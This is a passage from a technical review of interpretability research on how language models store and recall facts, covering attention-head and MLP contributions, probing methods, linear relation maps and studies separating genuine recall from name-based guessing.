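The subject heads alone would produce "Rome", which fits the Colosseum but isn't a country, and the relation heads alone would produce "Spain", which is the wrong country. "Italy" is the only word that both groups support, so adding their scores is enough to put it first, with 4 against 3 each for "Rome" and "Spain". With all four contributions included, and only these three possible answers, "Italy" has a probability of about 95%.

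In Pythia-2.8b, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's logit on average, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, excluding several components that suppress the answer. Removing the direct contribution of any one group made the model's predictions worse for every relation reported, though by very different amounts. For the real Colosseum prompt, the model ranked "Italy" first, followed by the wrong answers "Albania" and "Rome", as we would expect if it were adding up partly relevant contributions.

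The boundaries between groups are somewhat arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if at least ten times as much of its contribution comes from the subject as from the relation, and they say the mixed group in particular has fuzzy edges. More importantly, a component can be essential to a correct answer without containing the fact. A relation head that promotes every country equally doesn't connect the Colosseum with Italy, but without it the model might output "Rome".

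### How the circuits form during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined OLMo-7B at 40 points during training and again at the end. They used about 160 facts, such as capitals, landmarks, authors and film directors. For each predicted token, they worked backwards through the network and kept only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then sorted attention heads into those active across whole sentences, for entities, for one relation or for one answer.

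Most active attention heads were general at first, and specialised ones became more common during training. Between the first snapshot and the finished model, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads active across whole sentences increased from 94 to 233, those specific to a relation from 8 to 78, and those specific to an answer from 11 to 99.

The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after about 104 billion tokens of training text, and on facts whose answer is a person's name after about 293 billion. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names took longer because the training data contain more prominent people than prominent places, which gives the model more candidates to choose from. The correct name was often among the model's ten most probable answers before it became the most probable.

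Heads often changed roles, even after the model had become accurate. Only about a fifth of the answer-specific heads found in either the last snapshot or the finished model were in both. The two are far apart, since the last snapshot was taken at 838 billion tokens and training continued to 2.7 trillion. Even so, a list of the heads that recall a fact may apply to only one version of a model.

MLPs looked much steadier, but the method may exaggerate this. Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer's MLP as a single component, so they could not have seen changes among its thousands of neurons. They also used a much higher threshold for MLPs than for heads. The study doesn't show when attributes start to build up at the last subject token.

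### Is the attribute fixed at the subject or computed later?

When the subject comes before the relation, a left-to-right model computes the subject's vector before reading the question. If that vector contains the answer, it must contain the answers to other likely questions too. The athlete study supports this for sports, but sport is probably the best-known fact about most athletes. A model might load an athlete's sport automatically and load the athlete's birthplace only later.

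The logit lens measures only how closely the vector matches the output word, so the average rank of 999.5 does not show that the attribute is still absent. A vector can represent that someone plays basketball in a form quite unlike the word "basketball", and the head in layer 16 of Pythia-2.8b seems to convert one into the other. The accounts of Geva and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team are compatible on this point.

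Geva and colleagues differ more clearly from the additive account on what the relation does. They describe it as working like a query that picks out the right attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject changed with the question in an interpretable way, all of which dealt with countries. In their account, much of the selection happens when the contributions are added together.

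Which tokens hold information about the entity also seems to vary with the model. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found an attention head that attended only to the relation's words and still produced the right sport for each athlete. It no longer did so when they blocked attention from those words to the subject, so information about the athlete must already have moved to the relation's words. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also allows for enrichment and extraction at the relation and final tokens when the relation follows the entity.

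The newest evidence, from November 2026, supports parts of both accounts. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied facts that change over time in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts come from TempLAMA, a dataset built from Wikidata, and put the year first, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020.

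Part of the choice between answers for different years happens at the subject. When Niwa and colleagues copied the vector at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the first year's answer became more likely and the second year's less likely, while the likelihood of answers for other years hardly changed. A general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the effect was mostly specific to the person or organisation.

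The relation also affected which heads attended to the subject, roughly as the query account predicts. Niwa and colleagues selected the heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation, then removed the information those heads took from the subject. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for randomly chosen heads that made similar contributions.

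The final token also receives information directly from the year. Niwa and colleagues took what the final token had received from the year in one prompt and added it to a prompt with a different year. This closed 37% to 49% of the gap between the two answers, but almost none of it when they held the MLPs at the final token fixed. Those MLPs therefore helped choose between specific answers, whereas Chughtai and colleagues found that MLPs mainly raised the whole category of answers. The two results may be compatible, since Niwa and colleagues used larger models and compared answers that were each correct for some year.

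The two routes worked largely independently, and their separate effects added up to within 7% of their joint effect. The share of the combined effect that came through the subject depended on the relation. It was 64% to 75% for positions a person had held and 20% to 46% for sports teams. In prompts that give the year after the name, the subject's vector could not depend on the year, so the model would have to select between the answers later.

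## What can a probe read from an entity's activations, and what does that prove?

The logit lens can miss attributes that an entity's vector encodes differently from the output word. A probe can detect them because it learns from examples how to map the vector to the attribute. This also makes its results harder to interpret, since the probe may learn something from the examples that the model never uses.

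### Training a probe at every layer

Suppose we want to find the layers at which a person's mother tongue is decodable. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Collect names and mother tongues, for example from Wikidata.
2. Run the model on each name and save the activation at the last token of the name after every layer. Layer 0 is the token embedding, before any processing.
3. Put about 80% of the people in a training set and the rest in a test set, with nobody in both.
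4. Fit a separate probe at each layer, using only the training set.
5. Score the probes on the test set and plot the scores against depth.

Most probes are linear. For an activation $h$, the probe computes $Wh + b$, which gives one score per language, and picks the language with the highest score. Training adjusts the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. Researchers often prefer linear probes because a more powerful probe could compute part of the answer itself.

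A classifier like this can only choose among languages in its training set. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. Their probes also compute $Wh + b$, but the result should match the vector for the right answer's first token in the model's output matrix. A prediction counts as correct only if that token is the best match in the whole vocabulary. Random guessing would succeed about once in 100,000 tries.

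The probes were tested on Wikidata facts from T-REx with three Llama and Qwen models, using only facts for which the right first token was among the model's top three predictions. At the best layer, the probes were correct for 53% to 55% of facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. Scores were already well above zero at layer 0, peaked about 75% of the way through each model and dipped slightly at the end.

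These averages cover very different relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes got 86% of spoken languages right but only 35% of birthplaces.

The peak is also less precise than it sounds. On a larger set of 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, scores rose through the middle layers and then levelled off, so small differences decide which layer comes first. For people, the best layer was layer 12 of 40 in Phi-4, a Microsoft model, and the last of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The published scores also tend to be slightly high, because they come from the layer that did best on the held-out entities.

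### The last token or the whole name

The T-REx probes find a signal at layer 0, before any layer has retrieved anything, partly because they used the average of the vectors at all the name's tokens, not just the last one. At layer 0, that average contains every piece of a name like "Pierre Curie". A probe could learn from other people called Pierre that the answer is probably French, without any information about Curie himself.

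The last token alone would give the probe only "Curie" or part of it. On the larger dataset, the mean score for people rose from 0.44 at layer 0 to 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means the right token always ranks first. Ravfogel and colleagues say in one place that these results come from the last token and in another that they come from the average over tokens, so it is unclear how much of the name the layer-0 probes had. They report that the two choices gave similar scores.

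In later layers, averaging over a name's tokens dilutes what the model has computed at the end of the name, because it includes vectors from earlier, less specific tokens. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "Michael" in "Michael Jordan" is the same as for any other Michael that follows the same text. I expect the last token to be better for following recall through the layers, and the average to be the better layer-0 baseline because it covers the whole name.

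The choice of token also affects probe scores in other tasks. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell whether a model had taken an answer from its prompt or from memory. Their best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 out of 1 at the last token of the entity in the answer, and 0.92 to 0.93 at the first token the model generated.

Words in the prompt affect the vector at a name only if they come before it. "Lionel Messi" and "Lionel Messi plays the sport of" produce the same vector at the end of "Messi". But if the prompt first lists other athletes and their sports, the vector at "Messi" may already reflect that the prompt is about sport. Niwa and colleagues used year prompts to show that earlier words can change the subject's vector in this way. A probe on bare names is therefore a cleaner test of what the model associates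 with the name alone, while a probe on names in context is closer to how the model answers a real question.

### Relations as linear maps

A linear probe shows that some linear map can recover an attribute. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the model's own route from subject to answer is roughly linear. They proposed that for a given relation

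$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer. The model predicts the answer from $o$, the vector at the end of the prompt after the last layer. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every subject, so for the relation "plays the instrument", one map has to take Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar".

They did not train this map on correct answers. If $F$ is everything the model does between $s$ and $o$, then near one subject $s_0$

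$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0)$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Averaging this approximation over eight subjects gives $W$ and $b$. The resulting map responded too weakly to differences between subjects, so they multiplied $W$ by a constant, 2.25 in GPT-J.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations on facts that GPT-J predicted correctly. The factual relations came from CounterFact and Wikidata. In 48% of the relations, a linear map from the subject's activations gave the same first token as GPT-J for most subjects. Maps from the subject's embedding did much worse, so the early layers must add something the map uses. For company CEOs, no linear method matched GPT-J more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies.

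Relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training text tend to have better maps. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted these co-occurrences for 24 relations and measured how often editing the subject's vector with the map changed the model's answer. The counts and the edit success rates had a correlation of 0.82. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's or 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether the pairs reached this count early or late in training.

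Frequency may not directly cause linearity, since models also recall frequent facts more accurately. But high accuracy doesn't always come with high linearity. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, while edits based on the linear map worked only 44% of the time. The stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

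Linear maps decode some relations much better than others. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that much of the difference lies in the subject's vector. In OLMo-3-7B, the linear map matched the model's answer for the capital city of 87.5% of countries, but for the father of only 7.5% of people. They gave the model the neutral prompt "___ is known for" and used Jacobians to estimate which words each entity's vector made likely. Across 28 relations, the linear map worked better when this estimate ranked the model's answer highly, with a correlation of 0.74. The map may therefore do poorly for fathers because a person's vector contains little information about the father at that layer, rather than because the model decodes that information in a complicated way.

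Some scores are high because many answers share a first token. When OLMo-3-7B had to name a person's university, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could often match the model without distinguishing one university from another. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and the scaling constant using the same subjects they scored the maps on, which probably raises all the maps' scores a little.

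In GPT-J, the Jacobian method's map for the sport a person plays worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model stops representing the person at that point and prepares to predict the next word. But the Jacobian measures how much the answer depends on the subject's vector. Once attention has copied the sport to the end of the prompt, the answer no longer depends on that vector, even if a probe could still decode the sport from it. The probes on T-REx, which learned from the vectors directly, showed no such collapse.

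### How one vector could hold many facts

Linear maps would be easy to explain if the subject's vector were a sum of its attributes, which is the central idea of *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. Suppose a model has to store $R$ facts about each of $N$ entities. Ravfogel and colleagues give each attribute a code of $6\log_2 N$ numbers, each 1 or −1. An entity's embedding is the codes for its $R$ attributes placed end to end. For Miles Davis, one block would hold the code for "trumpet" and another the code for "American".

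The MLP then needs no facts of its own. When the prompt asks about an instrument, it lets the instrument block through and suppresses the others. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can do this with embeddings of length

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

For 4,096 entities and 16 relations, each embedding has $6 \times 16 \times 12 + 1 = 1{,}153$ numbers, and the MLP can be similarly narrow. If the embeddings were random, as in some earlier theories, attention and the MLP would need a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts, which is 65,536 here. The new scheme doesn't make the whole model much smaller, because it stores the facts in the embedding table instead.

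Small transformers trained on random facts seem to learn a similar solution. Those with trainable embeddings memorised all 65,536 facts with 128 numbers per embedding, while those with embeddings frozen at random values needed 512. Linear probes could read the attributes almost perfectly from the trained embeddings, but did no better than chance on the frozen ones.

In the strongest test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, invented a new set of facts to replace the old ones, and calculated embeddings to represent them. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions, which it could not have done if it had only stored the old answers.

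A pretrained language model cannot follow this scheme exactly. "Miles Davis" has at least two tokens, and "Miles" also belongs to other people, so no single embedding can hold all of Davis's attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the same structure forms in intermediate layers instead. The early MLPs could well put the attributes there, as Geva and colleagues propose, but the theory describes only how the attributes might be arranged after enrichment, not which weights supply them. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

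When the embeddings were too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the small transformers' errors (at three embedding lengths) were other attributes of the right entity. A large language model that stored facts this way might similarly give Davis's birthplace when asked for his instrument, at least for obscure people. Others could test this prediction in real models.

### Telling known entities from unknown ones

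An entity's vector can also indicate whether the model has any facts about the entity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models about their attributes. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

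The difference between how often a feature was active on known entities and how often it was active on unknown ones measured how well it separated the two groups. Some features were active almost exclusively on one group, across all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation improved up to about layer 9 and then levelled off. One feature responded to the real song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

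These features affect the model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly all of them, and removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The feature also reduced how much attention later heads paid to the entity's name, including heads that normally extract attributes. The researchers compared these effects with those of random features or directions.

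This is good evidence that the model uses a signal for whether it recognises an entity. It does not show which facts the model has stored, and the signal may partly track how familiar the name's wording is, since the "unknown" feature also responded to "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of a very well-known name. Ferrando and colleagues note that their labels are imperfect, because a model can guess some attributes of an entity it has no information about.

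### Answers the model does not give

A probe sometimes finds the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England was Oslo, and then asked for the fact. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. When they applied the linear map for the relation to the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time. The misleading text had changed the output without removing the fact from the subject's vector.

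Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that models fail to produce even without misleading text. They call this hidden knowledge. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and compared every correct answer with every incorrect one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of generating an answer, or from a probe on its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe's score gives a higher $K$ than any score based on the output.

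One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and using the probability of "True", ranked the correct one higher in five. The probe did so in all eight.

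Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, built from Wikidata triples about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. In all three models, the probe outperformed every score based on the output, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts.

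The probe read the activation after the model had processed both the question and a proposed answer. The result may therefore show that the model can recognise "Volvo Buses" as correct, not that it had retrieved "Volvo Buses" by the end of "B58".

Language models do seem to recognize facts more easily than they produce them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight models and found that they could verify a fact before they could produce it. But the probe in *Inside-Out* also beat the models' own verification, so easier recognition cannot explain the whole gap. Some of the rest may come from the probe's training, since it learned from labelled answers to other questions about the same four relations, while the models judged answers without such training.

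### What a score of 70% could mean

Suppose we train probes to predict people's mother tongue, using data on 600 French speakers and 400 English speakers. We train on 800 of these people and test on the other 200, of whom 120 speak French. The probe at layer 20 is right for 140 of the 200, or 70%.

Suppose a probe identifies the language of 140 out of 200 French and English speakers correctly, a score of 70%. Always answering "French" without using the activations would score 60%, so the probe gets only 20 more people right. With a test set this small, the margin of error is also about six points either way. Scoring each language separately helps. If the probe is right for 110 of the 120 French speakers and 30 of the 80 English speakers, its average over the two languages is about 65%, compared with 50% for always answering "French".

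Here are some invented results for other comparisons. The second column uses a stricter split, in which no first name or surname appears in both the training and test sets:

| What the probe learns from | Ordinary split | No shared names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it always answers "French" | 60% | 60% |
| Layer 20, with the training labels shuffled | 54% | 54% |
| Layer 20 of an untrained model | 64% | 60% |
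| Average embedding of the name's tokens | 66% | 62% |
| Layer 20 of the trained model | 70% | 67% |

Shuffling gives each person in the training set someone else's language, so the probe can't learn anything that would help with new people. A high score on new people would mean there was a mistake, such as the same person appearing in both the training and test sets. The shuffled probe would probably still score 100% on the training set, because an activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, which is enough for a linear probe to separate 800 people into almost any two groups. A score on the people used to fit the probe, like the one Emneby and colleagues reported for birth years, is therefore weak evidence.

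An untrained model has the same architecture but random weights, so it stores no facts. Its activations still differ from name to name, and a probe can learn from its training examples that "Pierre" usually means French. Under the stricter split, "Pierre" no longer appears in both the training and test sets, and the advantage disappears. Trained embeddings do a little better, perhaps because they place "Thierry", which the probe hasn't seen, near "Pierre".

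On the ordinary split, the layer 20 probe beats the embedding probe by only four points, or eight people. If the two probes disagreed on 30 people and the layer 20 probe was right about 19 of them, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The five-point gap under the stricter split looks more promising, but it needs a bigger test set. Even if the gap held up there, the middle layers might only better represent whether a whole name sounds French.

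Studies seldom run all these comparisons. Brink and colleagues trained classifiers on the text of their prompts alone. These classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.67, far below the study's best probes. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to predict whether a model would follow a false statement in the prompt or its own memory, and they scored up to 87%. As a check, the study also tested probes at the first token of the prompt, before the false statement had appeared, where they scored about 50%, as they should. Neither study probed for attributes such as mother tongue, but both checks would work there.

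### What else the probe may have learned

A probe can score well by learning the task from its training examples, even if the model itself never learned it. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and measured how well a probe could learn these labels. If the probe learns them almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Zhong, Friedman and Chen pointed out in 2021 that prompts optimised to extract facts can similarly pick up regularities in the facts used to optimise them.

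For entities, this random-label control is most useful when the same names appear in the training and test sets in different sentences. If the test names are new, their random labels are impossible to predict, so a probe will always appear to pass the control. The layer-0 and untrained-model baselines are then more informative. Another option is to avoid training a probe, as Hernandez and colleagues did by using Jacobians, but their method works only for linear relations and will miss facts encoded in any other form.

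Attributes are also often correlated. Most people whose mother tongue is French were born in France, so a probe trained on mother tongue might be reading birthplace instead. Similarly, if most of the software in a dataset comes from Microsoft, a probe trained to identify an entity's maker could do well by recognising only that the entity is software. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on entities that break the correlation, such as native French speakers born in Quebec. But there may be few such entities, and the model may have learned less about them.

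Frequent answers can inflate a probe's accuracy even when the training and test sets share no entities. Merullo and colleagues left out the relation that places landmarks on continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. Reporting the most common answer's share for each relation exposes this problem. A harder test puts some answers only in the test set, so the probe cannot have learned them as categories. An ordinary classifier would always fail this test, but a probe that predicts output vectors, like those of Ravfogel and colleagues, could pass it. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the model may hold the fact in a form that the probe could not learn from other answers.

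Some answers can be guessed from the entity's name. Tighidet and colleagues removed facts in which the subject and object looked alike, such as the location of Princeton University Press. But a filter based on spelling misses answers suggested by a French-sounding surname.

### Changing what the probe reads

None of these comparisons shows that the model uses what the probe has found. For that, researchers have to change the activation along the decoded direction and see whether the answer changes. Hernandez and colleagues used their linear maps in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the output vector $o'$ that the model produces for Cat Stevens and changed Davis's vector by

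$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ that keeps only its strongest directions. If the map describes how the model reads the instrument, adding $\Delta s$ should change "trumpet" to "guitar". For the relations whose results they plotted by layer, this worked about as well as replacing Davis's whole vector with Stevens's. Simply inserting the vector for "guitar" at the name gave different results, so the edits were not just writing the answer into the prompt.

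A failed edit can show that a probe is misleading, as it did for the birth-year probe of Emneby and colleagues. But it can also mean that the edit came too late or that the model has a second copy of the attribute.

Successful edits also call for caution. For almost every relation in Hernandez and colleagues' results, the edits worked more often than the maps predicted the model's answers. A map can therefore be good enough to push the model towards an answer without describing well how the model normally finds it. Large changes can also produce activations that never occur in ordinary text. Ferrando and colleagues added features at about twice the size of the activation, although their comparison with random features makes it unlikely that size alone explains the refusals.

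An edit to Davis's instrument should also leave his nationality unchanged. In their small transformers, Ravfogel and colleagues measured the share of edits that changed the intended fact, $A$, and the share of other facts that stayed the same, $C$. They combined the two as $\sqrt{A \cdot C}$, so an edit method that succeeded 90% of the time but preserved only 40% of the other facts would score 0.6. The same measure would be useful in pretrained models, where changing one attribute may also change correlated ones.

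Even a precise edit shows only that the model reads the instrument from that vector, not which earlier layer supplied it.

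## Is the model recalling the fact or guessing it from the name?

Many studies keep only the prompts that a model completes correctly, and treat a correct answer as a sign of recall. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) question this in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may recall where Lindgren was born, or may be guessing from her Swedish-sounding name. If a set of correct answers contains many such guesses, the layers that stand out in a trace may not be the ones that recall facts.

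### Cues that give the right answer

The most familiar cue for guessing a fact about a person is the person's name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) tested BERT on the native language of five French-speaking actors. BERT answered "French" for Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi and "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez. The wrong answers match what the names suggest, so BERT may have guessed "French" from Marais's name too, and its correct answer is weak evidence that it stores any facts about him.

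The answer can also be part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". Poerner and colleagues took facts from LAMA, Petroni and colleagues' set of Wikidata sentences. This overlap occurs in 12% of those facts, and in 81% of the ones about manufacturers. When they removed the overlapping facts, the smaller BERT model's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3%. It fell to 20.2% when they also removed facts about people whose first name or surname BERT associated with the answer. The remaining facts do not seem to be harder in general, because the same removals lowered accuracy by less than one point for a version of BERT that received a vector for the entity in place of its name.

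Some answers are common for a given prompt, so a model can guess them without knowing the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, hid the subject from BERT-large, leaving only "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with those it made when the subject was included. Cao and colleagues also built a Wikidata test in which every answer to a relation is equally common. The five most frequent answers to each relation covered 8% of the facts on average, but BERT's five most frequent predictions made up 52% of its predictions. Its accuracy on this test was 16.5%, compared with 30.4% on LAMA.

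Left-to-right models have components that could produce this last cue. In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found that the relation heads for "has the capital city" favour certain cities almost regardless of the subject. Because the contributions of different heads add up, a cue and a memory can both support the same answer.

Keeping only the model's correct answers still includes guesses that turned out to be right. Suppose a model recalls the nationality of 200 people out of 1,000 and guesses the rest from their names, getting 60% of those right. Of its 680 correct answers, 480 (71%) are guesses.

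### How many CounterFact answers could be guesses?

Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the set on which Meng and colleagues based their conclusions. They found a possible cue in 510 of them. Of these, 335 had only a prompt cue, 155 had only a name cue, and 20 had both. Among the 205 prompts about people, where they could test for name cues, they found one in 175.

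They also used Wikipedia page views from 2019 to estimate which subjects the model was likely to have memorised facts about. About 365 had a score of 1,000 or less, which they considered too obscure. The two groups overlap:

| | Score up to 1,000 | Score above 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible cue | 172 | 338 | 510 |
| No cue found | 193 | 478 | 671 |
| Total | 365 | 816 | 1,181 |

The paper's breakdown by popularity omits the remaining 28 prompts. Subtracting the 338 subjects with a possible cue from the 816 better-known subjects gives an estimate of about 478 exact recalls, or 40% of the 1,209.

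The true number of recalled facts could be higher or lower. A cue shows only that the model could have guessed, so the model may have recalled some of the 338. Some of the 478 may be lucky guesses, because the set has only one prompt per fact and Saynova and colleagues could not check whether the model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded.

GPT-2 XL generated part of many prompts, so some of them reveal the answer. For example, "[X] professionally plays the sport of ice" is followed by "hockey" whoever the subject is. For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject's name made the answer more likely, and 18 of these contained a cue to the answer. Eight other prompts contain the word "not". In one, the expertise of a medical association is not in the field of "medicine", which the dataset counts as correct.

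### Sorting completions into four groups

Saynova and colleagues then built new datasets, called PRISM, with a separate one each for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because the models have memorized different facts and have different biases. The datasets cover seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work, with at least five wordings for each relation. A prediction counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings.

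| Group | How they selected it | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Obscure real subjects; the prediction appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (it was Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects; a confident prediction with exactly one type of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
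| Exact fact recall | Better-known real subjects; a confident, correct prediction with no cue found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

The filter for name cues has the model complete "[X] is a common name in the following country:" and checks whether the original prediction is among the top ten answers. The filter for prompt cues replaces the subject with a word such as "He", "She" or "It". A third filter checks for overlap between the subject and the prediction. For example, GPT-2 XL predicted that Olre Hellspirit, an invented person, was "originally from Hell".

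The model cannot have memorised facts about invented subjects, so a confident answer about one must come from something other than recall. The researchers checked that no Wikidata entry had the same name as any of these subjects.

### What tracing and knockout found in each group

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts from each group, restoring clean activations after corrupting the subject. They reported the share of the lost probability that came back. They also repeated Geva and colleagues' attention knockout, which stops the final token from reading chosen words. For GPT-2 XL, the results were roughly as follows:

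| Group | Where restoring MLP outputs helped most | Largest drop from blocking the subject | Largest drop from blocking other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Final token, late layers | 7% | 50% |
| Guesswork | Final token, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | No clear peak | Little or none | 20% |
| Exact fact recall | Last subject token, middle layers | 80% | 15% |

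Only exact fact recall had the clear peak that Meng and colleagues interpreted as a sign of memory. Traces of both Llama models supported the same conclusion. This strengthens the original hypothesis, since the peak is clearest for answers most likely to come from memory and absent for ordinary sentences that need no stored fact.

The knockout results support Geva and colleagues' finding about the subject more than their finding about the relation. Exact recall depended on the subject even more than in their study, where blocking it cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the words that express the relation had much less effect than in their study, cutting the probability by 15% rather than up to 45%. The 45% figure may partly reflect guesses in the original set.

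In heuristics recall, if the name "Hideyoshi" suggests Japan, blocking the name should lower the probability of that answer. When Saynova and colleagues separated the cues, blocking the subject lowered the probability slightly for name cues and raised it for prompt cues, so the two effects partly cancelled out in the average. They could not fully explain why the effect of name cues was so small. Information about the name may already have moved to later words, where blocking the subject could not remove it.

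They also trained a small neural network to identify a prompt's group from its tracing results. It was right 73% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. These scores may be a little high, because different wordings of one fact could easily be in both the training and test sets. The exact recall group for GPT-2 XL, for example, has 1,322 prompts about only 191 facts.

### What an averaged heatmap can hide

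Saynova and colleagues next traced a mixture of 330 exact recalls, 340 heuristic recalls and 330 guesses. The average again showed a peak in the middle MLPs at the last subject token, although two-thirds of the prompts came from groups that had no such peak.

For example, suppose hypothetically that restoring those MLPs recovers 30% of the lost probability for exact recalls and 3% for each of the other two groups. If the three groups are the same size, the average is 12%. The heatmap still has an obvious peak if the other positions recover about 3% in every group. It would look the same if restoring those MLPs recovered 12% for every fact.

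Averaging raw changes in probability, as Meng and colleagues did, makes the problem worse because the prompts on which the model is most confident dominate the average. When Saynova and colleagues gave every prompt equal weight, the peak in the mixture was weaker.

Saynova and colleagues' result means that an average can have this peak even if many of the prompts don't involve recall, though they do not claim that the original heatmaps came from such a mixture. The claim about middle MLPs therefore applies to facts the model recalls, and not necessarily to every correct answer. Showing results for individual prompts, or at least for separate groups of prompts, would reveal the difference between recall and guessing.

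### How clean are the groups?

The filters miss some cues. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects in which no filter detected a cue. For example, it linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. More than half of the 1,771 predictions concerned capitals, and the researchers had no filter for the sound of a place name.

The same gaps affect the exact recall group, including two of the paper's examples. The prompt "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" is completed with "Japan", but Shibuya-kei is a style of music with a Japanese name, and the name filter covers only people. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so the model may also be able to guess the answer for Thomas Ong from his name. Requiring subjects to be fairly popular makes it less likely that such guesses are counted as recall, but does not rule it out.

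Some of the contrast between the groups could also come from familiarity or confidence rather than the source of the answer. Exact recall prompts have real, popular subjects and only correct answers, while heuristics recall prompts have invented subjects. The main traces used the highest-probability prompts in each group, and the lowest-probability prompts showed larger effects at the final token. A closer comparison would use equally popular people and equally confident answers, and vary only whether the name suggests the answer.

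All the prompts are in English and put the subject first, and the models date from 2019 and 2023. Repeating the experiment with newer models and more relations would be worthwhile.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

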